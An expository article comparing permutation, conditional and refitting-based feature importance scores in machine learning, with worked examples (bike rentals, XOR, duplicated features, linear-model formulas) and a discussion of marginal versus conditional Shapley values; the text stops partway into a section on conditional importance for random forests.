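# Perturbation, conditional and relative feature importance, and how to choose between them

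## What an importance score compares, and which questions it can answer

Feature importance methods are used to find out which inputs a prediction model needs. The inputs are called *features*, and the quantity the model predicts is the *target*. Each method gives every feature a score, which is roughly how much worse the predictions get when the model loses the information in that feature. Analysts use these scores to understand models too complicated to read directly and to decide which measurements to collect. Some also want to learn about the *data-generating process*, the real-world mechanism that produced the features and the target. The methods remove information in different ways, and their scores can disagree badly.

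A widely used bike-sharing dataset records the number of rentals on each of 731 days, along with features such as the weather, the season and the day of the week. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, trained a gradient-boosting model (a sum of many small decision trees) to predict daily rentals and computed a dozen different importance scores. The feature "year" scored clearly above zero on leave-one-in refitting, which compares a model that has only that feature with a constant guess. It scored about zero on permutation importance, where the analyst shuffles the year column without refitting the model, and also when they retrained the model without year.

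The scores for the year in the bike rentals data probably disagree because of another feature. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024), whose use of the dataset the later paper followed, included the number of days since data collection began in 2011, which is enough to work out the year. Both sets of scores are then right, because the year is informative if you know nothing else about the day but adds nothing once you have the day count.

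Permutation importance can also be the higher of the two. Using an hourly version of the same data, Hooker and Mentch (2019) found in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that temperature ranked high in a random forest (an average of many decision trees) when they shuffled it. It looked "quite unimportant" when they retrained the forest after shuffling.

### Risk before and risk after

Suppose a model *f* takes the features X = (X₁, …, Xₚ) and returns a prediction of the target Y. A *loss* L(Y, f(X)) puts a penalty on each prediction. For bike rentals this might be the squared error. For predicted probabilities it is often the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. The *risk* is the average loss over the whole population:

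R(f) = E[L(Y, f(X))]

Analysts don have data on the whole population, so they estimate the risk by the average loss on *held-out data*, rows that were not used in training. Ewald and colleagues insist on this for importance scores in particular, and cite an earlier demonstration that random noise features can look important on the training rows. This can happen because a model that has memorised some noise predicts those rows less well without it.

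The recipe behind the scores is then a subtraction:

importance of Xⱼ = (risk after the information in Xⱼ is gone) − (original risk)

*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) applies the software package of the same name to simulated data with four features, where the target is 2x₁ + x₃ plus a little noise. In one run, the model had a mean squared error of 0.07 on held-out rows. Shuffling x₁ raised the error to 6.46, so x₁ scored 6.39, the increase in error.

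That number is in units of the loss, so it means little unless the reader knows which loss the analyst chose. When Burk and colleagues switched to a different type of model and measured performance by R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for, x₁ scored 1.62. R² cannot exceed 1, so a drop of 1.62 takes it well below zero, which means that the model with x₁ shuffled did much worse than always guessing the average. An importance score of this kind is therefore not a feature's share of the model's accuracy, and the scores need not add up to the total.

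All the methods make this subtraction, but they remove the feature's information in different ways. The analyst can keep the fitted model and replace the feature's values, either by shuffling them or by sampling new ones conditional on all the other features or a chosen few. She can also train a new model without the feature. Leave-one-in refitting instead starts from a constant prediction and measures how much the risk falls when a model is trained on the feature alone. SAGE averages a feature's contribution over all subsets of the other features.

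### Three questions about the data

Interpreting such a difference in risk requires a definition of what it means for a feature to carry information about the target. Two variables Xⱼ and Y are *independent*, written Xⱼ ⊥ Y, when knowing one does not change the probabilities for the other, so that P(Y | Xⱼ) = P(Y). They are *conditionally independent* given other variables G, written Xⱼ ⊥ Y | G, when learning Xⱼ does not change the probabilities for Y once G is known, so that P(Y | Xⱼ, G) = P(Y | G).

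Association here means any statistical dependence, which is broader than correlation. For example, if X follows a standard normal distribution and Y = X², then X completely determines Y, but their correlation is zero (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026, *Null importance*).

Ewald and colleagues use these definitions to separate three questions that an analyst might have about a feature Xⱼ. (X₋ⱼ stands for all the features except Xⱼ.)

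1. Is the feature associated with the target at all? The answer is no exactly when Xⱼ ⊥ Y.
2. Is it associated with the target given all the other features? The answer is no exactly when Xⱼ ⊥ Y | X₋ⱼ.
3. Is it associated with the target given a chosen set G of other features? The answer is no exactly when Xⱼ ⊥ Y | G.

Their example is a doctor who has measured several biomarkers in her patients and knows who has the disease. She may want to know which biomarkers are associated with the disease (question 1). She may also want to know whether she needs a particular biomarker for the best possible prediction, or whether the other measurements already cover it (question 2). Finally, she may ask whether a smaller group of biomarkers, such as a cheap blood panel that every patient gets anyway, can replace the expensive biomarker (question 3).

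A yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others, as two small examples show.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are fair coins, each 0 or 1, and the target Y is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 (the XOR, or "exclusive or", function). Whether X₁ is 0 or 1, Y is 1 half the time, so X₁ ⊥ Y and the answer to question 1 is no. But once X₂ is known, X₁ determines Y, so the answer to question 2 is yes. In terms of risk, a model with both coins is never wrong, a model without X₁ is wrong half the time, and a model with only X₁ is no better than guessing.

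The other example is a noisy copy. Let X₁ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, let the target equal X₁, and let X₂ be X₁ plus noise with variance 0.1. Under squared error, the best constant guess has a risk of 1. The best prediction from X₂ alone reduces the risk to about 0.09, so the answer to question 1 is clearly yes. But X₁ alone already gives a risk of 0, which X₂ cannot improve, so the answer to question 2 is no. The year and the day count are in the same situation.

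The coins are independent of each other, while the noisy copy depends on its original. Raskutti and colleagues prove that if a feature is independent of all the other features, a no to question 2 implies a no to question 1. A feature can therefore be informative alone but redundant given the others only if it depends on them. The XOR case, however, can occur even when all the features are independent.

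Question 3 also needs its own answer. Suppose the noisy-copy example has a third feature that is unrelated to the target and to the other two features. X₂ is still as informative about the target when we know only the third feature, but it adds nothing once we also know X₁. Ewald and colleagues conclude that no single score can give insight into more than one of the three kinds of association. That seems right in general, apart from the exception just mentioned for features that are independent of the rest.

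### When redundant features all score zero

A no to question 2 means only that the feature is dispensable *while all the others stay*. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) considers the extreme case of two features that each determine the other exactly. Both get a conditional score of zero because each is redundant given the other, however much weight either has in the true formula for the target. The scores would be zero even if the two features together carried all the signal about the target.

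Something close to this happens in practice, and with plain shuffling too. In *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a worked example from the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a random forest diagnoses breast cancer with about 97% accuracy on test data, yet permutation importance shows none of its features as important. The features overlap so much that the forest can spare any one of them, but a doctor who dropped every measurement scored as unimportant would have none left to diagnose from.

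Reyero Lobo and colleagues nevertheless want the definition of importance to include question 2. Their "minimal axiom" requires that a feature's importance be zero if and only if Xⱼ ⊥ Y | X₋ⱼ. Their worry is legitimate. In a simulation with two features correlated at 0.6, where only the first enters the formula for the target, the conditional version of SAGE also gives the second a positive score. A scientist who reports every feature with a positive score as a discovery will then include many that are merely correlated with the features that determine the target.

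They also grant that purposes differ. In predicting house prices, the number of rooms and the floor area overlap, and whether to lower both scores because of this depends on whether the analyst wants unique contributions or just useful predictors. But adopting the axiom already settles part of that choice. To a doctor looking for anything associated with the disease, a noisy copy of the best biomarker is useful and may be a cheaper test. Raskutti and colleagues decline to name a correct definition of importance and instead ask the analyst to say which kind of irrelevance a score of zero should mean, which is more useful for a reader with a particular decision to make.

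### What the model uses

The three questions so far are about the data, and a model is only a tool for answering them. Other questions are about the model itself. For example, a bank's auditor may want to know whether the credit model now in use responds to an applicant's age, regardless of how age relates to repayment in the population.

Raskutti and colleagues define xⱼ as irrelevant in this sense if changing it while the other inputs stay fixed never changes the model's output. This definition does not refer to a data distribution. They then show how far the answer can differ from the answer to question 2. Let X₂ be an exact duplicate of X₁ and let the target equal both. The model f(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ predicts perfectly. It uses x₁, because its output is 0 at the point (0, 0) and 1 at (2, 0), even though x₁ adds no information to x₂. The model f(x) = x₂ makes the same prediction on every row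 that can occur, but it ignores x₁. Data from this population cannot distinguish the two models, so we can only ask whether x₁ is used by a particular model.

Burk and colleagues distinguish three possible subjects of an analysis. *Model importance* concerns one fitted model. *Learner importance* concerns a training procedure, which the analyst usually has to run repeatedly on different samples to see how much its models tend to rely on a feature. *DGP (data-generating process) importance* concerns the *optimal model*, which has the lowest possible risk under the chosen loss. Analysts don't have that model in real applications, so they approximate it with the strongest learner their resources allow.

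The quality of the approximation matters a great deal, because a weak model can produce a score that reveals little about the data. In another example from Raskutti and colleagues, X₁ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, X₂ = X₁², and the target equals X₂. X₂ adds no information, since it can be computed from X₁. But if the analyst considers only linear models, removing X₂ from the table raises the risk from 0 to about 0.09, because the best remaining linear model is a constant guess of ⅓. X₂ gets a positive score because a linear model can't square X₁. With a learner flexible enough to do that, X₂ would have scored zero.

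The choice of loss also limits which features a score can detect, even for the optimal model. Under squared error, the optimal model predicts only the target's mean given the features. Ewald and colleagues describe a target whose mean depends on one feature and whose spread depends on another. The optimal model ignores the second feature, so replacing that feature's values does not increase the loss. The feature scores zero even though it is associated with the target whichever other features are known. Cross-entropy would detect it if the model predicted the target's whole distribution.

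### What would happen if someone changed the feature

If the doctor wants to treat the disease, she needs to know what happens to the target when someone *sets* the feature to a new value. A feature can have a high importance score on any of the methods and still have no causal effect on the target. Ewald and colleagues give the standard warning that symptoms help to predict a disease, but treating them does not affect it.

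The reverse error, taking a conditional score of zero to mean that a feature has no effect, gets less attention. Raskutti and colleagues consider a chain in which X causes M and M causes Y, with no other route from X to Y. For example, X could be a drug, M blood pressure and Y strokes. Once we know a patient's blood pressure, knowing whether they took the drug adds no information about their risk of a stroke, so the answer to question 2 is no and the drug's conditional score is zero. The drug still affects the risk of a stroke, but it scores zero because the table also contains blood pressure, through which it works.

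If an experimenter assigns the values of Xⱼ at random, question 1 has the same answer as the causal question, because Xⱼ is then independent of the target exactly when setting it to different values makes no difference to the target's distribution. This holds only for question 1. In a randomised trial of the drug, a model that also contains blood pressure readings from after the treatment would still give the drug a conditional score of zero. The temperatures in the 731 days of bike rentals were not assigned at random. With data like that, inferring an effect from an importance score requires an experiment, or assumptions from outside the data about what causes what.

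## Permutation importance: shuffling one feature on its own

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 along with the random forest. It is one of the oldest importance scores and one of the fastest to compute, since the analyst only has to shuffle a column and run the fitted model again.

In a random forest, each tree trains on a random subset of the rows, so the left-over rows can serve as test data for that tree. Breiman shuffled the feature among those left-over rows, measured how much worse each tree predicted, and averaged the results over the forest. This only works for models built this way. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, shuffle the input to the whole model instead, which works for any model that predicts from a row of features.

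### The algorithm on five rows

The documentation page scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* gives the general procedure roughly as follows:

1. Compute the fitted model's performance on a table of data, preferably held-out rows.
2. Shuffle one column, leaving the other columns and the target alone.
3. Compute the performance of the same model on the altered table.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, and subtract the average result from the original performance. (With a loss, where lower is better, subtract the other way round.)

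Suppose a model predicts 2x₁ + x₂ and we have five held-out rows. The last three columns of the table show the results of shuffling x₁ once.

| Row | x₁ | x₂ | Target | Prediction | Squared error | Shuffled x₁ | New prediction | New squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 16 |
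| 4 | 4 | 1 | 11 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 36 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 13 | 14 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 1 |

The mean squared error rises from 2 to 12.4, so x₁ scores 10.4 on this shuffle. The prediction for row 2 improves because the new value happens to cancel the original error. Other shuffles give different scores, such as 32 when the column is reversed. The average over all 120 possible orders is 16 for x₁ and 6.88 for x₂. Analysts approximate this average by repeating the shuffle and averaging the scores.

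Fisher and colleagues remove the randomness by combining every row with the x₁ value of every other row. Five rows make twenty such pairs, with a mean squared error of 22, so the error rises by 20. This is more than the shuffling average of 16 because a shuffle sometimes gives a row its own value back, leaving its error unchanged, and the twenty pairs exclude those cases. The shuffling average is a fifth too low with five rows, but only a thousandth too low with a thousand rows. Fisher and colleagues prefer to report the ratio of the two errors, here 22/2 = 11, though they note that most of their results also hold for the difference.

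### The score of a linear model

The average of 16 follows from a short formula. Suppose the model is linear, f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ, and write e = Y − f(X) for its error on a row. If we replace Xⱼ by another value X̃ⱼ, the prediction moves by βⱼ(X̃ⱼ − Xⱼ), and the new error is

e + βⱼ(Xⱼ − X̃ⱼ)

Squaring this and averaging over the population gives the new risk:

E[e²] + 2βⱼ E[e(Xⱼ − X̃ⱼ)] + βⱼ² E[(Xⱼ − X̃ⱼ)²]

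The first term is the original risk. The middle term is zero if the errors are uncorrelated with both the old and the new values, and the two have the same mean. What remains is the rise in risk:

importance of Xⱼ = βⱼ² × E[(Xⱼ − X̃ⱼ)²]

This is the squared coefficient times the mean squared difference between the old value and the new one. So far nothing depends on how the analyst draws the new value, as long as the middle term stays zero. Shuffling makes X̃ⱼ an independent draw from the feature's own distribution, and two independent draws differ by twice the variance in mean square. Therefore

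PFIⱼ = 2 × βⱼ² × Var(Xⱼ)

In the table, x₁ has a coefficient of 2 and a variance of 2, which gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16.

The factor of 2 arises because shuffling adds error in two ways. Replacing the whole column with its average would raise the risk by only βⱼ²Var(Xⱼ), which is the increase from not knowing the feature. Shuffling also puts in wrong values, which move the prediction as much as correct values would and so raise the risk by the same amount again.

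The scores can therefore add up to more than the model's entire performance. In a scikit-learn example, a ridge regression (a linear model with coefficients shrunk towards zero) trained on data from diabetes patients reaches an R² of 0.356 on held-out rows. Its four highest permutation scores, averaged over 30 shuffles, are 0.204, 0.176, 0.088 and 0.056, which sum to 0.524. A sum above R² is not surprising, since by the formula the scores of a linear model with independent features add up to twice its R².

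The formula doesn't include the correlations between the features. Hooker and Mentch prove a version of it for linear models fitted by least squares, and it holds however strongly the features depend on each other. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a related result for nonlinear models. If a model predicts perfectly, its permutation score under squared error is the mean squared change in its prediction when the feature's value changes.

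### What the score measures

Fisher and colleagues call permutation importance *model reliance*, which is a better name because it measures how much one fitted model's accuracy depends on one column. They suggest using it to find inputs that need precise measurement, or scenarios that may cause a model to fail. scikit-learn's documentation warns that a feature with a low score in a bad model could be very important in a good one.

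Models that predict perfectly can still give the same feature different scores. Take the duplicated feature from the previous section, where X₂ always equals X₁ and the target equals both, and let the variance be 1. Every model of the form ax₁ + (1 − a)x₂ predicts perfectly, and the formula gives x₁ a score of 2a². That is 2 if the model uses only x₁, 0.5 if it splits the weight evenly, 0 if it uses only x₂, and 8 if the model is 2x₁ − x₂. Scikit-learn's documentation warns that correlated features get low scores, which describes the even split, but they can also get high scores, as x₁ does in 2x₁ − x₂.

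The score also doesn't measure whether the model *uses* the feature. Suppose an overfitted model predicts x for a target that is independent of the feature X. Shuffling X doesn't change the model's expected error, so X scores zero even though it determines every prediction. (The formula 2βⱼ²Var(Xⱼ) doesn't apply here because the model's errors are correlated with the feature.) If the target is instead −X, with variance 1, shuffling reduces the risk from 4 to 2. Fisher and colleagues mention such models, which treat a negative relation as a positive one, and point out that another model usually performs at least as well without relying on the feature.

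The bank's auditor therefore can't conclude from a permutation score of zero that a credit model ignores an applicant's age. A better test is to compare the model's predictions before and after shuffling age, without using the target. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that the mean squared change in the predictions is zero if and only if the model does not depend on the feature.

### A positive score without an association

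A positive permutation score does not prove that the feature is associated with the target. In a counterexample from Ewald and colleagues, X₁ follows a standard normal distribution, X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, and the target Y is a standard normal variable independent of both. The model is f(x) = x₁ − x₂.

On every real row the two features cancel, so the prediction is 0 and the risk is 1, the variance of Y. Shuffling x₁ makes the prediction the difference between two unrelated values, and the risk rises to the variance of Y − X̃₁ + X₂, which is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Shuffling x₂ instead has the same effect, so both features score 3 − 1 = 2, although neither carries any information about the target.

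Better training would not remove the problem, because the model already makes the best possible prediction for this target, 0, on every row that can occur. The score of 2 is also arbitrary. The model 10x₁ − 10x₂ makes the same predictions on real data, but its score for x₁ is 200.

Permutation scores can mislead even when features are independent. In the XOR example from the previous section, the two coins are independent and neither predicts the target alone, but shuffling one of them makes a perfect model wrong half the time. Under cross-entropy the score is infinite, as Ewald and colleagues note, because the model then gives probability zero to outcomes that occur. The positive score correctly reflects the coin's association with the target given the other coin (question 2), but it doesn't show that the coin is associated with the target on its own (question 1).

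Ewald and colleagues also state when the inference is safe. If Xⱼ is independent of the other features *given the target*, a non-zero permutation score implies that Xⱼ is associated with the target:

Xⱼ ⊥ X₋ⱼ | Y and PFIⱼ ≠ 0 ⟹ Xⱼ and Y are dependent

To see why, suppose the condition holds but Xⱼ is independent of Y. Then Xⱼ is independent of Y and the other features taken together. Shuffling Xⱼ therefore leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the risk doesn't change and the score is zero.

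Both counterexamples violate the condition. Once we know the XOR target, one coin determines the other, and a copy always determines its original. Most real datasets also violate it. For the bike rentals, the condition would require temperature to be independent of season among days with the same number of rentals. It is more plausible for two symptoms that arise separately from one disease and share no other cause.

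Without the condition, a non-zero score shows only that the feature depends on the target, the other features, or some combination of them. In another special case, where the feature is independent of all the other features, the same argument shows that a non-zero score implies the feature is associated with the target given the others, so the answer to question 2 is yes.

Inferring from a zero score that a feature is independent of the target requires much stronger assumptions. Ewald and colleagues prove that the inference holds for the optimal model under cross-entropy when the feature is independent of the other features, both overall and given the target. An analyst can rarely check all of these conditions, so a zero score is weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant.

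### Predictions where there are no data

The counterexample with x₁ − x₂ works because shuffling creates rows that the data could never contain. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes pregnant men as common as pregnant women. The model saw no such men in training, so its predictions for them depend on how that type of model extrapolates.

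Hooker and Mentch tested how much this matters with ten features, each distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The target was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. Features x₁ to x₅ had a weight of 1, and x₆ to x₁₀ had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All the features were independent except x₁ and x₂, whose correlation parameter was either 0 or 0.9. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 rows, ranked the features by permutation importance, and averaged the ranks over repeated simulations.

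With no correlation, all three types of model ranked the features in the order of their weights. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear models still did, but the forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, even though all five have the same weight, and often above x₉, which has a larger weight. In a variant with lower weights for x₁ and x₂, more data fixed the problem when the correlation was weak and reduced the two features' ranks when it was strong.

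A smaller experiment shows how a forest can give an irrelevant feature a substantial importance score. The target was x₁ plus noise, and x₂ was correlated with x₁ at 0.9 but had no influence of its own. With 200 training points, nearly all the data lay along the diagonal where x₁ and x₂ are similar, so a tree could predict well there by splitting on either feature. Suppose both features are low in one row, and shuffling makes x₂ high. The new point lies in a region with no training data. Some trees predict the average target of rows where both features are low, which is about right. Other trees, which split on x₂, predict the average of rows where both are high, which is far off. These predictions increase the forest's error and therefore the importance score of x₂.

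The neural networks' average prediction in the empty corners was less biased, but their predictions there varied widely from one training sample to another. That variability also adds to a feature's apparent importance.

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation and got a partly different result. At a correlation of 0.9, the forest's scores for x₁ and x₂ rose again, but the neural network's stayed close to their values for independent features. The network's mean squared error was about 0.01, which is the variance of the noise, so it had probably learned something very close to the true weighted sum, which extrapolates correctly. The forest's error was 0.12. Correlated features alone therefore don't inflate the scores; it depends on what the model predicts in the empty regions.

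These studies define the correct importance score differently. Hooker and Mentch judge the rankings against the linear formula, which gives x₁ in the ten-feature simulation a score of 2 × 1² × 1/12 ≈ 0.167 whatever the correlation. Borgonovo and colleagues instead use the score that x₁ would get if its new values respected its relation to x₂, which is 0.033 at a correlation of 0.9. By that standard, even the linear model's permutation score is five times too high, although the model extrapolates perfectly. Only the forest's excess over 0.167 is therefore an extrapolation error, and the gap between 0.167 and 0.033 comes from the difference in definitions.

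The same ambiguity affects the test for distorted scores in *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025). A forest's prediction for a row is an average over the training rows that end up in the same leaves. The test measures how far a shuffled row is from those training rows, and compares this with the distance after shuffling an added column of random numbers, which can't create impossible combinations. In simulations with 500 rows, p-values were around 0.0001 for features correlated at 0.75. For features correlated at 0.25, most p-values were between about 0.3 and 0.8, and the permutation scores were barely inflated.

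In one of those simulations, six features formed two correlated blocks, and two more were independent of everything. All eight had the same weight in the target, so by the linear formula (with equal variances) they should tie. Permutation importance instead ranked the two independent features last, while conditional importance ranked them first. Neither ranking is correct, though Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional one as the truth. The test is still useful as a warning that a forest is extrapolating, and it takes little compute. It fails when there are many features, because distances in high dimensions all become similar.

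The distortion can be very large on real data. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to the Boston housing data, which has 506 rows and 13 features. The model predicted well, with an R² of about 0.92 on test data. When they shuffled ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, the mean squared error rose by about 220. The variance of the house prices is only 84, so the model did far worse with ZN shuffled than if it had always predicted the average price. When they changed ZN only in ways consistent with the other features, the error rose by only 0.72. A random forest on the same data showed little of this distortion, although forests were the model that failed in the simulations.

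### Why an auditor may want the impossible rows

The extrapolation objection assumes that the analyst only cares about realistic rows. Someone checking whether a model is safe to deploy may also care about unrealistic ones, because a sensor can fail, a clerk can type a number into the wrong field, and an applicant can lie on a form. The Boston regression would predict absurd house prices from a garbled ZN value, so the 220 is a correct warning to anyone about to use it. Likewise, the forest that split on x₂ did depend on it, even though x₂ was irrelevant.

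Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give the theoretical basis for this reply in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish an object's true features from the numbers fed into the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but we can change the number in the "age" field without changing the person or the other fields. The inputs cause the program's output, regardless of the causal relations in the outside world. To find the effect of one input, we should therefore change it and leave the others alone, which means ignoring the correlations between them.

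This is a good reason to look at impossible rows, but permutation importance is a crude way to do it. It compares the prediction for an impossible row with the target of the real row it came from, yet a pregnant man has no correct target. It also averages over all rows, which can hide a rare but disastrous failure, and it only tries the combinations that shuffling one column produces. An auditor would learn more from the distribution of predictions on shuffled rows. Borgonovo and colleagues plotted this for the Boston regression and found a long tail of extreme predictions that the score does not show.

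### True to the model or true to the data

The disagreement about impossible rows became a general debate, mostly about *Shapley values*, which divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. The method reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each feature with the average change it makes to the expected prediction. The features that are still hidden can be filled in two ways. *Marginal* replacement draws their values without regard to the known ones, as shuffling does, while *conditional* replacement draws them from their distribution given the known values.

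Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal replacement in general. In their main example, X₁ and X₂ are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and the model is f(x) = x₁, which ignores x₂. For the row (1, 1), the expected prediction is ½ before we know either feature. If we learn x₂ first, conditional replacement raises the expected prediction to 1, because x₁ must also be 1. If we already know x₁, learning x₂ adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders of learning the features, conditional replacement gives x₂ a credit of ¼, whereas marginal replacement gives it zero.

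They also ran experiments with linear models, where marginal replacement came closer to the correct attribution. These experiments are less convincing because they define a feature's correct attribution as its coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is exactly the marginal Shapley value for a linear model. They therefore show that the marginal version is easier to estimate, but not whether it is the right thing to estimate.

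Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that no one choice is right in general. Their first case is an applicant who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the average value. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much faster. This was almost guaranteed, because marginal replacement simulates changing one feature while the others stay fixed. But that is also the kind of change the applicant asked about, at least if she can change her features separately.

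In Chen and colleagues' second case, a biologist is looking for genes that determine the response to a cancer drug. They used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep only one gene from a correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40. The lasso may have kept the wrong gene from a group, and conditional replacement gives some of the credit to the right one.

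Part of that advantage came from the choice of model. Marginal values reflected the correlations better when Chen and colleagues switched to an elastic net, because this linear model spreads its weights over correlated features. A researcher who wants to learn about the data can therefore account for correlated features when choosing a model, before choosing an importance score.

Chen and colleagues' answer, that the choice depends on the purpose, has held up fairly well. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) adopts it, using marginal replacement by default and conditional replacement as a check. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends marginal replacement for debugging a model and conditional replacement for measuring what is predictive in the observed data. *InstaSHAP* (2025) objects that marginal methods emphasize the model's algebraic form too much and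 the statistics of the data too little. The models x₁ − x₂ and 10x₁ − 10x₂ are an extreme example.

Conditional replacement requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) points out that errors in that estimate carry over to the explanation. Rankings can also remain unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that equally good models can disagree about which of two correlated features matters more, and extends the proof to conditional Shapley values, though these can separate the two features if their true coefficients differ. People may find marginal explanations easier to follow, though a clear explanation can still be misleading. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a variant that draws every hidden feature separately, which creates even more impossible rows than ordinary marginal replacement.

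These arguments apply only partly to permutation importance. Janzing and colleagues mainly object that conditional replacement gives credit to a feature that the model ignores. This can't happen with any perturbation importance score, because if the fitted model ignores a column, replacing its values leaves every prediction unchanged, however the analyst draws the new values, and the score is zero.

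Redrawing a feature given the others can understate the importance of a feature the model uses. In the example with f(x) = x₁, suppose the target also equals x₁. Then x₁ gets a permutation score of 0.5 under squared error. If the analyst instead redraws x₁ given its copy x₂, every row gets its old value back and x₁ scores zero, although it determines every prediction. The result about the genes doesn't carry over either. Conditional Shapley values share the credit among correlated genes, but redrawing one gene given all the others tends to lower the scores of the whole group.

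## Conditional importance: redrawing a feature given all the others

Conditional importance keeps the fitted model, as permutation importance does, but replaces the feature's values with ones that fit the other features in each row. Suppose an analyst wants to score temperature in the bike rentals data. Shuffling would give some January days a July temperature. For the conditional score, she instead gives each day a new temperature that is plausible for its season, month, humidity, wind and other features. This removes any link between temperature and the number of rentals that the other features don't account for.

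Ewald and colleagues define the replacement value X̃ⱼ by two conditions:

X̃ⱼ ~ P(Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ) and X̃ⱼ ⊥ Y | X₋ⱼ

The first condition means that the new value relates to the other features just as the old one did. The second means that the analyst draws it without looking at the target. The score is again the rise in risk:

CFIⱼ = E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

If every feature takes only a few values, the analyst can shuffle the feature being tested among rows with the same values for all the others. With continuous features, hardly any two rows match in this way, so she needs a *sampler*, an auxiliary model that draws the new values.

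For a feature that is independent of the others, redrawing is the same as shuffling. If the other features determine the feature exactly, as the day count determines the year in the bike data, every row keeps its original value and the score is zero.

### Why a non-zero score needs no assumptions about the model

Suppose the feature adds nothing about the target once the others are known, so that Xⱼ ⊥ Y | X₋ⱼ. The distribution of a full row is then a product of three factors:

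P(X₋ⱼ) × P(Y | X₋ⱼ) × P(Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ)

A row with a redrawn value has the same three factors, because that is how the analyst drew it. Original and altered rows therefore follow the same distribution, and any model has the same risk on both, however badly it fits and whatever the loss. The score is zero. Turned around, this gives the rule that Ewald and colleagues state:

CFIⱼ ≠ 0 ⟹ Xⱼ and Y are dependent given X₋ⱼ

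The corresponding rule for permutation importance needed an extra condition. Without it, x₁ and x₂ got positive scores in the model x₁ − x₂, even though they were identical and unrelated to the target. Their conditional scores are both zero, because redrawing either feature given the other returns its original value.

The proof assumes that the new values come from the exact conditional distribution, but analysts have to estimate that distribution. A good model gives some protection against a poor estimate, because if the model has learned to ignore an irrelevant feature, the feature's score is zero whatever values the analyst puts in. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) calls this double robustness, meaning that either a good model or a good sampler is enough to detect an irrelevant feature.

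A score of zero proves less, and what it proves depends on the loss function. If the model is optimal under cross-entropy, zero implies that the feature and the target are independent given the other features. *Disentangled Feature Importance* proves that if the model is optimal under squared error, zero implies only that the feature doesn't change the target's mean once the others are known.

### The score of a linear model

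For a linear model whose errors are pure noise, replacing Xⱼ raises the squared error by βⱼ² × E[(Xⱼ − X̃ⱼ)²], as the derivation for permutation importance showed. The old and new values are now two independent draws from the same conditional distribution, so their mean squared difference is twice the variance that remains once the others are known:

CFIⱼ = 2 × βⱼ² × E[Var(Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ)]

Permutation importance uses the full variance of Xⱼ where conditional importance uses the variance that remains given the other features. For two normally distributed features with variance 1 and correlation r, the remaining variance is 1 − r². At a correlation of 0.9, this is 0.19, so the conditional score is about a fifth of the permutation score.

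A similar formula holds for nonlinear models. Under squared error, the score of Xⱼ under the optimal model is twice the average variance left in the model's prediction when every other feature is known. *Disentangled Feature Importance* halves this score, which makes it equal to the increase in risk from retraining the optimal model without Xⱼ. Some papers, including *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), call this increase "conditional importance".

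The score is an average over rows, so it can hide large differences between them. *LUCID* (2026) splits it into one score per row. In one of its examples, three features follow independent standard normal distributions, and the model predicts x₁ when x₃ is positive and x₂ otherwise. All three features have an average score of 1. But the score of x₁ is 1 + x₁² on a row where x₃ is positive and 0 on a row where x₃ is negative, because redrawing x₁ there doesn't change the prediction.

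### The original version for random forests

The idea comes from Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*. In one of their examples, a study of hospitals, high rates of complications after surgery were correlated with high mortality. Hospitals that take many serious cases have more of both, so the correlation disappeared when the researchers compared only patients with similarly severe illnesses. A model that already includes severity therefore gains little from the complication rate.

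Under plain shuffling, a feature's score depends on its links with the other features as well as its link with the target. Strobl and colleagues wanted a score that depends only on the link with the target, so they proposed shuffling the feature within groups of rows where the other features are the same.

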